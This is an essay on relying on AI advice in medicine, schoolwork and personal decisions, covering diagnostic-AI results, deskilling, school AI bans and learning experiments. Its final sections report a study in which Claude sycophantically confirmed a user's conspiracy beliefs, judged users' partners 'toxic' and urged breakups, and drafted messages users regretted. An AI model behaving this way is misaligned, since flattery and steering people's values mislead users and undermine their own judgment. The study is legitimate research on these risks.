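### What newer systems can do

Bean and colleagues ran their trial between August and October 2024, and much better models have since replaced the three they tested. The most striking recent result comes from Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which researchers described in *Science* in October 2026. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains that earlier medical systems typically took in all of a patient's symptoms and test results at once. MAI-DxO simulates a panel of experts who decide what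 to ask, then which tests to order, and revise their hypotheses as results come in.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that Microsoft's system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians found it in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. The physicians worked individually, and the comparison did not include the specialist teams who would often handle the harder cases. But the choice of physicians is hard to accept as the explanation for such a wide gap on ordinary emergencies, and the claim that an AI can know more than its user may even understate the system's ability.

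A system that asks questions also addresses one of the failures in the Oxford researchers' trial, in which people left out important information. It might not solve the problem, though, because the answers in the *Science* study came from written cases. The woman may misunderstand a question or not know the answer, and she cannot order an ultrasound from home. Microsoft plans a study with a Boston hospital in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO themselves and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians'.

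There are good reasons to wait for that study before assuming the benefit will reach patients. Bean and colleagues found that a model could score above 80% on exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded on the matching scenario. They also repeated their trial with another AI playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 61% of cases, far more often than the real people did. Their results also barely predicted which scenarios real people would find hard.

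Other recent findings are more mixed. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model got the diagnosis right or nearly right in 67% of emergency cases, against 55% for physicians. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study in which models were accurate on final diagnoses but weaker at the earlier stage, where the woman still is, of listing the possibilities a doctor should consider. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), which compares models' advice about seeking care with that of physicians, found that even strong models sometimes recommended unnecessary care, missed necessary care, or changed their advice when the patient's wording changed in medically irrelevant ways.

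Some of those changes are easy to cause by accident. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, a paper on the health service OpenAI launched in January 2026, cites earlier evidence that mentioning reassurance from family or friends can lead a model to give less urgent advice. If the woman adds that her husband thinks it's nothing, the chatbot may repeat his opinion in medical terms.

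### Following too readily and refusing too readily

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system suggests without checking it against other evidence. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than the alternative, often after seeing the algorithm make a mistake. Automation bias leads people to resist fewer of an AI's errors, and algorithm aversion leads them to accept fewer of its corrections.

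Surveys and experiments on health advice may overstate the problem of aversion to AI, because they mostly recorded what people intended to do. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a 2026 review, found that people intended to follow a chatbot's advice less than a physician's, and that they trusted a physician less when they learned that he used AI for diagnosis. In the British trial of personal advice by Luettgau and colleagues, three quarters of people later said they had done what the chatbot suggested.

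People often fail to notice when the advice is wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants correctly overrode an AI's mistakes only about 40% of the time. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. The woman has a busy week and would like to hear that the leg can wait, so she is least likely to check that answer, even though it could hurt her most.

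Many researchers have tried having the AI explain its advice, but this has mostly not helped people catch its errors. In the hotel review experiment, highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised the share of corrections people accepted from 30% to 39%, but barely changed how often they resisted errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports gains of two to four percentage points in appropriate reliance, and also no improvement in overriding wrong advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people accepted more corrections when explanations included examples than when they only pointed to important features, but people who saw examples resisted fewer errors than those who saw no explanation.

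Such a trade-off can be worth making. If an explanation led the person in the worked example to accept 24 corrections instead of 21, and to resist one error instead of two, her overall score would rise from 75 to 77 even though she caught fewer mistakes. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the extra mistake is about.

Evidence may work differently from explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who said they relied more on the AI used its explanations more, while those who used the underlying evidence reported relying on the AI less. This is a correlation, and people who are already wary may be more likely to look things up. Still, a chatbot's explanation comes from the same source as its answer, whereas a health service's page on leg swelling gives the woman a separate source to compare the answer with.

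### What happened to doctors who used AI routinely

A doctor's own knowledge may help her rely on AI more wisely, but a Polish study raises the question of whether she keeps that knowledge when she works with AI. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can help by marking suspicious spots. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021 and examined how well their doctors did when it was off.

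The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* reports that the study covered 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before their centres adopted AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without AI. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills Endoscopists* gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop, so the true drop could be slight or very large.

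The study compared two periods, so it cannot establish that AI caused the drop in detection. The patients, the workload or something else at the centres may also have changed, although the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Detection fell at all four centres, but by very different amounts, The Hospitalist reports. The Decoder notes that the study involved only one AI system and highly experienced doctors. Beginners might lose less because they have less skill to begin with, or they might never learn the skill properly, a problem the next case examines in students.

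The published figures are also partly reassuring. Among patients with at least one adenoma, the doctors found an average of 0.22 advanced adenomas before AI and 0.28 after. Multiplying these averages by the share of patients who had any adenoma gives about six advanced adenomas per 100 examinations in both periods. On these rounded figures, the doctors missed more of the less dangerous growths than before, but about as many of the dangerous ones. However, the numbers are small, and less dangerous growths can become dangerous later.

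It also seems unlikely that doctors who had done thousands of examinations forgot within months what an adenoma looks like. They may have become less watchful because they were used to having a system point things out. Budzyń and his co-author Marcin Romańczyk do not conclude that doctors should avoid AI. The Decoder reports that experts want hospitals to monitor performance and have doctors practise regularly without AI.

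### Whether to defer to a more accurate adviser

If the AI is more accurate than the woman, it may seem irresponsible for her to overrule it. Schemmer and colleagues, drawing on earlier work on automation, accept this when the AI's errors follow no pattern a person could detect and only accuracy counts. She should then always follow whichever of the two is right more often. In the worked example, each time she overrides the AI on a question picked at random, she replaces an answer that has an 80% chance of being right with one that has a 60% chance. Over ten such overrides, she loses two correct answers on average. If the leg were her son's, he would bear the risk, and it would be hard to defend her taking it just to feel that the decision was hers.

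The argument is sound, but two of its assumptions often fail for someone typing at a kitchen table.

It assumes that the AI is more accurate on the question as she has put it. A system's score on complete case files does not measure this, and in the trial by Bean and colleagues a large part of the models' advantage disappeared when people described the symptoms themselves. Suppose she took a long flight last week and did not mention it. If she rejects the advice to wait because the flight worries her, she is using information that the AI lacks, so its better record does not show that she is wrong. She would do better to mention the flight and ask again than to reject the advice outright, because she would still benefit from whatever advantage the AI has.

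It also assumes that all errors are equally bad. According to the paper on ChatGPT Health, advice to wait can delay or prevent life-saving treatment, while unnecessary advice to seek care mainly uses up appointments. If a missed clot would be 50 times as bad as a wasted appointment, the woman should ring whenever the chance of a clot exceeds one in 51, or about 2%. So even if the chatbot justifiably puts the chance that the leg is harmless at 95%, she has good reason to ring. She can accept its probability completely and still reject its advice, because "wait a few days" also depends on a judgment about which risks are worth taking. Whether to defer on questions of value is a separate matter, which belongs in the discussion of assistants that judge and decide for their users.

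Those who think people should use their own judgment usually appeal to understanding or to responsibility. If the woman understands that a clot can travel from the leg to the lungs, she will recognise sudden breathlessness on Wednesday as an emergency. If she has only been told to wait, she may keep waiting. But she can learn this by asking the chatbot or reading about clots, without making her own diagnosis. The benefit of understanding is therefore a good reason to ask the chatbot to explain its advice, but a rather poor reason to override it.

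The appeal to responsibility is stronger for doctors than for patients. Patients routinely defer to doctors, and people don't generally consider that irresponsible. The woman is responsible for choosing a suitable adviser, telling it what it needs to know, and checking its advice when a mistake would be serious. A doctor also has a duty to catch errors, because the patient expects her to, and she fails in that duty if she approves whatever the system proposes. Schemmer and colleagues mention this duty of oversight in high-stakes decisions but set it aside to focus on accuracy.

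Yet oversight can also do harm. In the worked example, a supervising doctor makes patients safer only if she rejects more errors than corrections from the AI, or if the errors she rejects are the dangerous ones. If AI caused the drop in the Polish centres, she may also get worse at this unless she sometimes works without it. Patients on those days might get slightly worse care for the sake of later patients. Hospitals can decide whether this is worthwhile and tell patients about it, much as they do when a trainee operates under supervision.

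At the end of 2026, most people with a symptom have good reason to defer to a chatbot on general medical facts, but weaker reason to defer to it on what to do about their own bodies. A chatbot is very likely to be right about what causes one leg to swell, for example, but there is far less evidence that it will correctly decide what a particular person with a swollen leg should do, based on a few typed lines.

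### Thinking before asking

If people accept convenient answers too easily, perhaps they should have to think before they see one. Designers can delay the advice or require users to commit to their own answer first. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing. Schemmer and colleagues had people answer first, though only to measure reliance, and their results suggest that this is not enough. Participants who received unexplained advice were right 55.5% of the time before seeing it and 53.9% afterwards. Committing to an answer may also make people defend it, which helps when they are right but makes them refuse corrections when they are wrong.

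An assistant could also adapt its explanations to how much the user trusts it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes offering supporting explanations when trust is low, because they can keep a sceptic from dismissing good advice, while a trusting user tends to accept plausible explanations without examining them. But the assistant must estimate how much its user trusts it, and a company that can do that could also use the estimate to make its product more persuasive.

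Nobody will impose any of this on the woman at home, but she can do a version of it herself. She should start with the facts, because the chatbot depends on her description and her own diagnosis is likely to be poor. Before typing anything, she could note when the swelling started, whether the leg is painful or warm, whether she has been travelling or ill in bed, and what medicines she takes. (A later case covers the privacy of these details.) She should leave out her own theory and her husband's. Then she can ask what other information the chatbot needs and what would make the problem urgent. If it recommends waiting without asking whether she is short of breath, she has reason to doubt the advice.

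When she and the chatbot still disagree, she can act on the more serious of the two assessments. She does not need to know which is right, and the rule guards against the tendency in the trial by Bean and colleagues to underestimate how serious a problem was. Using it for every ache would send people who could have stayed at home to the doctor, and clinics have limited appointments. It suits cases where a dangerous cause is realistic and a phone call takes little effort. A clot is a realistic explanation for an unexplained swelling in one leg, so she should ring the doctor today.

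## Letting students use AI for schoolwork

The woman's son has a history essay due on Friday about the causes of the First World War. A chatbot could write it in under a minute, or it could explain the alliances of 1914 until he understood them well enough to write about them himself. His school set the essay because writing it should teach him something. A more accurate answer was plainly better for his mother when she asked about her leg, but a better essay does him no good if he learns less from it.

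### What New York and Los Angeles decided

On 2 September 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States restricted their students' use of generative AI, which produces text, images or other content on request. New York's ban lasts for one school year and covers preschool classes for two-year-olds through eighth grade, when most pupils are 13 or 14. The ban affects nearly 600,000 children, two thirds of the city's enrolment, according to the New York City Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). High schools may run five supervised pilot programmes for at most 50,000 students, and all high school students get two 45-minute lessons on how AI works and its risks. Students with disabilities and those learning English keep the tools they need.

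Los Angeles went further, with a one-year moratorium that covers all of the district's estimated 378,000 students, though only on the district's own devices (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). Before the moratorium, students aged 13 or over could use approved tools after taking a digital citizenship course, according to K-12 Dive.

Los Angeles described its decision mainly as a pause while it reviews how schools use AI and what safeguards they need. New York cited concerns about learning. New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* warns that generative AI can help students "bypass thinking they need to do themselves" and can crowd out contact with teachers and classmates. The mayor also objected to companies profiting from children's data.

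Some critics think the bans go too far. *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* (Klein, 2026) quotes Jean-Claude Brizard, who runs the education nonprofit Digital Promise. He called New York's policy a "knee-jerk reaction" and predicted that richer children would learn to use AI at home while poorer children would not. Other critics want stricter limits. Kelly Clancy, who leads a parents' group in New York, complained that the city had made high school students guinea pigs, and K-12 Dive reports that a coalition there wants the pause extended beyond a year and to all ages. *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (Axios, 2026) reports that school board candidates in Chicago are signing a pledge for a three-year moratorium.

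It is also unclear how far a district can ban AI when companies have built it into so many other products. Victor Lee, a Stanford education researcher, points to translation apps, slide designers and search engines in Klein (2026), *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*. Los Angeles told students not to interact with the AI summaries above Google's search results, but students have usually read a summary before they decide to ignore it. Clancy calls it "a lazy argument" to give up on a ban because AI is everywhere. But in November Google announced that schools would have to opt in to AI to keep using its search engine, according to Yu (2026), *How will LAUSD respond to Google’s AI mandate?*.

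Neither ban stops the son from using AI on his own phone in his bedroom, where he does most of his homework, so he and his mother still have to decide whether he should use it, whatever their district does. *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools* cites a 2025 national survey in which 54% of middle and high school students said they had used AI for school.

### Whether unused abilities decay

The case against AI in schoolwork rests largely on an older argument about machines and the mind, which Danaher traces through three writers. In 1911 the philosopher and mathematician Alfred North Whitehead wrote that civilisation advances by increasing the number of important operations people can perform without thinking about them. He compared thinking to a cavalry charge, which a general can order only a few times in a battle and should save for decisive moments. On this view, a machine that does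 routine mental work frees people for more important thoughts.

In *The Glass Cage* (2014), Nicholas Carr disputes Whitehead's argument. The argument works only if people spend the effort they save on something better, and Carr thinks they may lose the ability to do so. He starts from the generation effect, a finding from the 1970s that people remember material better when they have had to work at it. He infers that a tool that removes the work will also weaken memory and understanding.

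His main evidence comes from Christof van Nimwegen and colleagues, who asked people to solve a puzzle about ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river. Some used software that showed which moves the rules allowed, and others had no such help. The people with help solved the puzzle faster at first, but over time those without it needed fewer moves and made fewer mistakes. Eight months later, the people who had worked without help also remembered the solution better.

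Danaher accepts that abilities probably decay in this way but denies that this is always bad. His bank's software sorts his spending and suggests a budget, so he no longer keeps track of his money in his head, yet he saves more than he used to. He also cites research suggesting that people who are short of money or time think less well because the shortage occupies their minds, so an assistant that took over some of their chores might improve their thinking. He considers decay a serious objection only if it spreads well beyond the task or destroys an ability that is valuable in itself. As a rule, he suggests, it is probably best to avoid AI assistance when the task is valuable in itself, the decay is likely to be widespread, and the practical benefits are slight.

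This is a sensible rule for adults, for whom Danaher wrote it, but it gives odd results at school. Few people would say that a page of quadratic equations is valuable in itself, so the rule, read strictly, gives a pupil no reason to do the page unaided. The exercise is useful only as a means of learning, but pupils learn from it only if they do it themselves.

The objection to AI is also stronger at school than elsewhere, because critics do not have to show that the damage spreads to other abilities. If a student uses a chatbot for algebra and fails to learn algebra, the school has failed at what it was trying to do, even if his other abilities are unharmed. "Decay" is not quite the right word for this, since he never had the ability, whereas the experienced doctors in the colonoscopy study already had the skill.

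David Krakauer, whom Danaher also discusses, distinguishes complementary tools from competitive ones. An abacus is complementary because it trains its user. People who become skilled with one can do sums without it by picturing the beads. A calculator is competitive because it replaces the skill, and people who have used one are no better at arithmetic without it. Krakauer considers AI assistants competitive.

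A chatbot replaces the son's effort if he asks it to write a paragraph on the assassination in Sarajevo, but it may train him if he asks it to question him until he can explain why a murder in Bosnia brought Britain into a war. What he can already do also matters, since even a calculator does little harm to a student who has learned arithmetic and is now studying physics. Experiments can test at least how much the type of request matters.

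### What students learn when they use AI

Bastani and colleagues tested both kinds of use in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). Nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school practised mathematics in class. Some had a plain GPT-4 chatbot, some had a version that gave hints, and the rest had only their books and notes. All then sat an exam without AI. Students with the plain chatbot did 48% better than the book group during practice and 17% worse in the exam. Those with the hint version did 127% better in practice but scored about the same as the book group in the exam.

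The hint version therefore prevented the harm but produced no measurable gain, and a teacher who looked only at the practice scores would have thought both groups were doing well. Walker, Fesler and colleagues point out in a Stanford review published in November 2026 that the hint version had guidance from teachers as well as an instruction to withhold answers, so it is uncertain whether the hints made the difference.

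One of the newer experiments in their review gave the opposite result. Cao and colleagues (2026) gave 199 American college students feedback from GPT-5, a much stronger model. Students who immediately received the correct answer with an explanation later scored higher than those who first received encouragement and hints. Seeing an answer may do no harm if the student also reads an explanation, or college students may handle answers better than schoolchildren do. Before this experiment, an earlier review from the same group, AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, had described tools that reason step by step as more promising than ordinary chatbots.

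In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin looked more closely at how people use AI. They had 52 programmers, most early in their careers, learn a library (a collection of ready-made code) that none of them knew. Those who worked with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who worked without one, and they had not completed the work reliably faster. Programmers who let the assistant write the code or repeatedly fix their errors averaged below 40%. Those who asked it about concepts, or made sure they understood the code it wrote, averaged 65% or more.

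That is a large gap, but the programmers chose their own way of working, and some of the groups had only a few members. People who ask for explanations may be more curious, and might have learned more with any tool. The experiment by Contractor and Reyes (2026), also in the Stanford review, has the same problem. They had 211 American undergraduates learn an unfamiliar technical subject with AI or with traditional resources. The AI group knew more, both immediately and a week later, and students who had mainly asked for explanations kept their gains better than those who had mainly had AI draft essays.

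The best-known study in this field is among the weaker ones. Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, recorded the brain activity of 54 people while they wrote essays. According to *PAUSE* (2026), people who used ChatGPT showed the weakest connections between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and remembered them poorly. Some effects seemed to persist when they later wrote without help, which the researchers called "cognitive debt", but only 18 people took part in that stage. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, criticise the small sample, the analysis of the brain recordings and inconsistencies in the reported results, and doubt that others could reproduce the analyses.

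Even if the recordings are sound, they do not show damage. A brain presumably does less when a program writes the sentences, just as legs do less in a car. The poor memory is more relevant to the son, who would find it hard to discuss an essay in class if he could not remember it.

Better evidence of harm comes from ordinary schoolwork. Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) studied an online mathematics platform that American schools and colleges use. Some problems were text, which students could easily paste into a chatbot, and others depended on graphs. After the release of ChatGPT, students spent less time practising the text problems than the graph problems. On supervised tests, where cheating was harder, they also did worse on text problems relative to graph problems. A general decline in students' mathematics would not easily explain the difference, because the same platform supplied both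 kinds of problem. The gap may have closed since then, but only because current chatbots can also read graphs from photographs, which lets students skip both kinds of practice.

Walker and colleagues searched a collection of 1,686 papers and found only 52 with strong evidence of cause and effect. In these studies, students generally learned more when AI explained material, guided practice or commented on their work than when it did the work for them, but neither use had consistent effects. Several tutoring tools taught students no more than ordinary materials did, and no study established that gains last long term. Most of the recent studies took place in higher education, and only five of those on students' use involved American schoolchildren.

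Students often enjoyed working with AI more even when they learned no more from it, so the son's sense that the chatbot is helping is weak evidence that he is learning more.

The experiments support the claim that people learn little from work they did not do, which is unsurprising but still a reason for schools to be concerned. They do not establish Carr's broader claim that relying on machines weakens thinking in general, because they mostly tested students on the same material they had practised, within minutes or days.

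### Whether adults have to keep their skills up

If the son ought to learn to write an argument, his mother might wonder whether she should keep practising too. She has not written anything longer than an email in months, and the chatbot writes better than she does.

The case for a general duty is weak. People have always let skills go when something better came along, and losing a skill such as saddling a horse rarely wrongs anyone. Danaher thinks a skill may not be worth keeping up even as insurance against being left without the assistant, because people are now rarely cut off completely. Practice takes time, and the woman has a job and a family. She may also get better at directing AI systems, which could be more useful to her than the skill she loses.

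Particular duties are easier to defend, because they arise from what other people depend on. Besides the doctor who has to catch an AI's errors, there is the translator who certifies a contract and has to be able to read both languages. A teacher who can no longer write a clear paragraph will struggle to explain what is wrong with a pupil's. They can't discharge these duties by pointing out that the machine is usually better, since people rely on them for the occasions when it is wrong. This reason lasts only as long as their checking does more good than harm. (Whether people who lose skills also lose power over their lives is a question for the next case.)

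A person may still want to keep a skill because she enjoys it or because it is part of who she is. Danaher, for example, wants to keep reading philosophy himself, no matter how well a program could summarise it. These are good reasons to practise, but she does not owe it to anyone else to do so.

The woman knows roughly what she gives up when she stops writing, because she has done it. Her 13-year-old son can't yet know whether he would value being able to work out an argument on paper, and if he never learns, he will have fewer ways of finding out. Adults already make children learn to read for this reason, and it justifies more interference with his use of AI than with hers.

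### A ban, a better tool or a different exam

A temporary classroom ban on AI is reasonable for young children, mostly because so little is known about its effects on them. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration*, a paper on primary school mathematics, suggests that younger pupils are probably worse at judging a chatbot's answers because they are still learning to monitor their own thinking. Since pupils often learn no more from even the better tools than from ordinary materials, a seven-year-old probably loses little by waiting a year.

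Brizard's worry about poorer children is serious, but it assumes that richer children benefit from using AI at home. If they mostly use it to finish their homework, they may fall behind instead. Walker and colleagues found little new evidence on whether AI widens or narrows inequality. Brizard's objection is stronger for teenagers, because they will soon need to use AI at work and an adult could teach them to use it well.

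New York may not learn much from its year. A student in the pilot of Quill, a reading and writing tool, uses it for 15 minutes a week, or about nine hours over a 36-week school year. An effect would have to be large to show up after so little use. The ban also leaves teachers free to plan lessons with AI. In the most directly relevant experiment in the review, Sungu and colleagues (2026) gave secondary school teachers in Turkey an AI tool, which the teachers used mainly to generate teaching materials that they hardly revised. Their students became less motivated and less confident, although nobody had told them that the teachers were using AI. Test scores did not fall overall, but they fell among students of the weaker teachers.

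Redesigning the tool might keep the explanations and remove the shortcut, but the details seem to matter a great deal. Oreopoulos and colleagues (2026) added an AI tutor to mathematics software in American middle schools, and students gained on the material they practised only when they had to answer three questions correctly in a row before moving on. Even then, the researchers found no reliable overall improvement on a later test. In an experiment with college students, requiring them to attempt a task before consulting AI made no significant difference. A tool that withholds answers also can't do much for students who can get them from another chatbot.

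The remaining option is to base the son's grade on what he can write in a classroom without a phone. A chatbot's essay would then earn him no marks, and his teacher would not have to guess who wrote it. But unaided exams are not new, and they do not reliably make students practise. The Turkish students faced one, and students on the American mathematics platform took supervised tests, yet many seem to have taken the shortcut anyway. They may have mistaken finished answers for progress, or preferred less work now to a better mark later.

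Short unaided tests every week or two might work better, because a student would find out early if he had not learned the material. This is a guess, since the experiments used such tests to measure learning and did not vary how often students took them. Replacing every essay with a test would be a mistake, because planning an argument over several days is a separate skill and some students write badly under time limits. A teacher could keep the essay and ask each student to spend five minutes explaining it.

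For older students, then, allowing AI for explanations and frequently checking what they can do without it fits the evidence better than a complete ban. Schools could adopt this without waiting for a perfect AI tutor. Los Angeles has time to consider it. *LAUSD wants to hear from parents* (Yu, 2026) reports that the district is surveying parents, students and staff, and that its committee will make recommendations by the end of the school year.

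The son's essay is due on Friday. He should first ask his teacher what help she allows, because handing in a chatbot's essay as his own would deceive her and be unfair to classmates who wrote theirs, even if he learned as much as he would have by writing it. If she allows explanations, he can have the chatbot go over the alliances with him and then quiz him on them. He should close the chatbot before he starts writing. Once he has a draft, he can ask it where the argument is weak and fix those places himself. His mother can check whether he learned the material by asking him why Britain went to war, even if she doesn't know much about 1914.

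## Letting an assistant judge and decide

At lunch the woman asks an assistant to choose her next phone contract, and it finds a cheaper one that suits her. She then asks it the harder question of whether to accept a promotion that pays more but would keep her at work three evenings a week. She tells it that her son is 13. The assistant says she should accept, because she has earned the recognition and her son is old enough to manage.

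No scan could show whether that answer is right, because it depends partly on how much she values money and ambition compared with evenings at home. She could not tell the assistant this because she had not worked it out herself. Accepting the promotion on the assistant's word may turn out well for her, but it would be unclear how much the decision was her own.

### Being led away from one's own values

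*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied how often conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude carry this sort of risk. It calls the harm situational disempowerment. A person is disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments do not reflect her own values, or her actions do not fit those values. A conversation disempowers her to the extent that it moves her in any of these directions.

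Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might lead him to believe that the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there. Or he might know the facts but give in to pressure during the conversation without noticing, and conclude that economic needs should come before the environment. Or, short of time, he might keep his beliefs and values but have the assistant write his public comment, and send one that misstates his position. An assistant could also mislead him into opposing a project he would have favoured.

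The definition concerns what happens to a person, regardless of which abilities she keeps. The man who sent the wrong comment could still have written the right one. Deskilling therefore counts only when people need the lost skill to see their situation accurately or to act on their values. Sharma and colleagues do not think people lose power when they get GPS and forget how to navigate by the stars, but a boy who never learns to work out an argument may lose more.

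One difficulty is that the definition assumes people have values settled enough to depart from. Suppose a good conversation leads the woman to care more about her evenings than she did this morning. Her judgment has changed, but most people would call that thinking. Sharma and colleagues reply in part that by values they mean deep principles that hold across situations, not passing preferences. Even so, the difference between learning and distortion seems to depend on how the change came about, which the definition hardly covers.

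A transcript also rarely shows what a person values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this to a doctor, who has the potential to disempower a patient because she controls his prescriptions and much of what he knows about his illness. She disempowers him if she doesn't act in what he considers his interest. The assistant's advice about the promotion creates the same potential, but it doesn't disempower the woman if she would have made the same decision after a month's thought. The researchers counted disempowerment as actual only when the conversation contained some sign of it, such as regret or an action based on a false belief.

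### What 1.5 million conversations contained

The conversations took place between 12 and 19 December 2025. About 60% were with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. Language models read the conversations to protect users' privacy. A small model first removed conversations that were irrelevant to the question, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation's potential to distort beliefs, value judgments and actions as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated whether the user was vulnerable, was attached to the AI, depended on it or treated it as an authority. Models then described the conversations that showed these patterns, a program grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group. Phrases quoted in these summaries are illustrations, not users'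 exact words.

When the researchers compared the ratings with human ones, more than 95% were within one level. This is a weak test on a four-level scale, because a program that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe cases.

Opus found severe potential to distort beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgments or actions was rarer. When moderate cases are included, however, potentially distorted beliefs are the least common of the three. The researchers analyzed 13,172 moderate and severe cases in which people handed over actions or decisions, 7,883 in which they handed over value judgments, and 7,200 with potentially distorted beliefs.

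Rates also varied by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did about 5% of those about health. For software development, which made up about 40% of use, the rate was below 1%. So the overall figure is a poor guide to the woman's risk when she asks about her family, although the 8% includes milder cases than the 0.076% does.

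Claude distorted users' beliefs more often by sycophantically agreeing with them than by making things up. For example, it confirmed one user's suspicion that relatives and government agencies were conspiring against him. When Claude made value judgments, such as calling partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and telling users to leave them, users had nearly always asked for the judgment directly, and they rarely questioned it. As for actions, Claude often wrote complete messages for users to send.

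Some users treated Claude as an authority, most often as a mentor or expert. Others called it "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. According to one summary, the most dependent users asked questions such as whether to shower or eat first. Some of this was probably play, since the summaries mention role-playing and the model also flagged conversations in which the user was the master and Claude the servant.

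Signs of actual disempowerment were rare. Opus found distorted actions in 0.018% of conversations (roughly 270) and distorted beliefs in 0.048% (roughly 720). One summary describes about 50 cases in which people sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on, often to partners or relatives. Many soon regretted it, and the summary includes the phrase "It wasn't me." Most people who had acted on false beliefs, for example by ending a relationship, kept believing them.

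Sharma and colleagues regard these rates as a lower bound, because people who regret a decision may never return to the conversation to say so. This is probably right for beliefs, but regret is an uncertain sign of disempowerment, because people also regret angry messages they wrote themselves, including some that expressed their values well.

### Approval, and a rise nobody can explain

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average when there were signs that users' value judgments or actions had actually been distorted, but it stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs. Apparently, people like definite answers until they regret acting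 on them, and they don't object to false beliefs they haven't recognized as false.

High approval could be a problem if developers train models to earn it. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores answers during training, on 360 artificial conversations designed to prompt an assistant to take over. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change the share of disempowering answers, which suggests that such training neither strongly encourages the problem nor corrects it.

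In the rated interactions, the share with moderate or severe potential rose during 2025, most sharply around June. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but the rise took months, which doesn't fit a sudden effect of new models. Conversations about personal matters became more common, but the share also rose within those subjects. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. The people who leave ratings may also have changed. If newer models make fewer obvious mistakes, fewer users complain about them, and personal conversations make up more of the remaining ratings. It isn't possible to tell from the data which of these explanations is right.

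The transcripts come from one company's chatbot, and people may use other chatbots differently. The researchers also saw each conversation in isolation and did not know what the user would have done without it. If Claude tells a woman that she must leave her violent husband, the conversation may well be flagged because Claude made a value judgment for her, even though the advice may be the best she has received.

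### Three conditions for choosing freely

Danaher asks whether AI assistants threaten any of three conditions of autonomy, which he takes from the philosopher Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986): comprehensible reasons, adequate options, and freedom from coercion and manipulation. Unlike the definition of situational disempowerment, these conditions concern how someone reaches a decision, so having accurate beliefs is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet them.

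An assistant can improve her options by narrowing them. There may be hundreds of phone contracts, and a shortlist of three gives her a choice she can make, though Danaher notes that the evidence on whether too much choice paralyses people is mixed. With the promotion, the problem was too few options. She asked whether to accept it, and the assistant said yes. Neither considered whether her employer might agree to one late evening instead of three.

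The condition about reasons looks harder to meet, because nobody can fully trace how a model reaches a recommendation. Danaher replies that choosing to defer is itself a choice, and that a person can understand her reasons for it. The woman has a good reason to let the assistant pick her contract, since it can compare more of them over lunch than she could in a week. To defer about the promotion in the same way, she would need reason to think the assistant is good at judging what matters to her, and she has hardly any.

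The reply also covers less than it seems to, because deciding in January to trust an assistant does not by itself amount to deciding what it recommends in June. Similarly, someone who signs a power of attorney chooses an agent without thereby choosing everything the agent later signs.

Danaher accepts that completely automatic deference, in which a person follows the assistant without ever deciding to, is a serious problem. But this leads to what he calls the paradox of internal automaticity. People do many things without thinking, such as answering "I love you" with "I love you". If it is bad for a machine to bypass conscious thought, it is unclear why it should be fine for a habit to do so. One possible answer is that people control their own habits better than they control a company's software. Danaher is not sure this distinction holds, because many habits also come from outside, including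 the habit of deferring to social superiors.

A further difference makes the answer more persuasive. A woman who always buys the same brand of coffee gets the same coffee each time. If she always accepts whatever an assistant recommends, the company that runs it can change what she buys by changing the assistant, and she may not notice.

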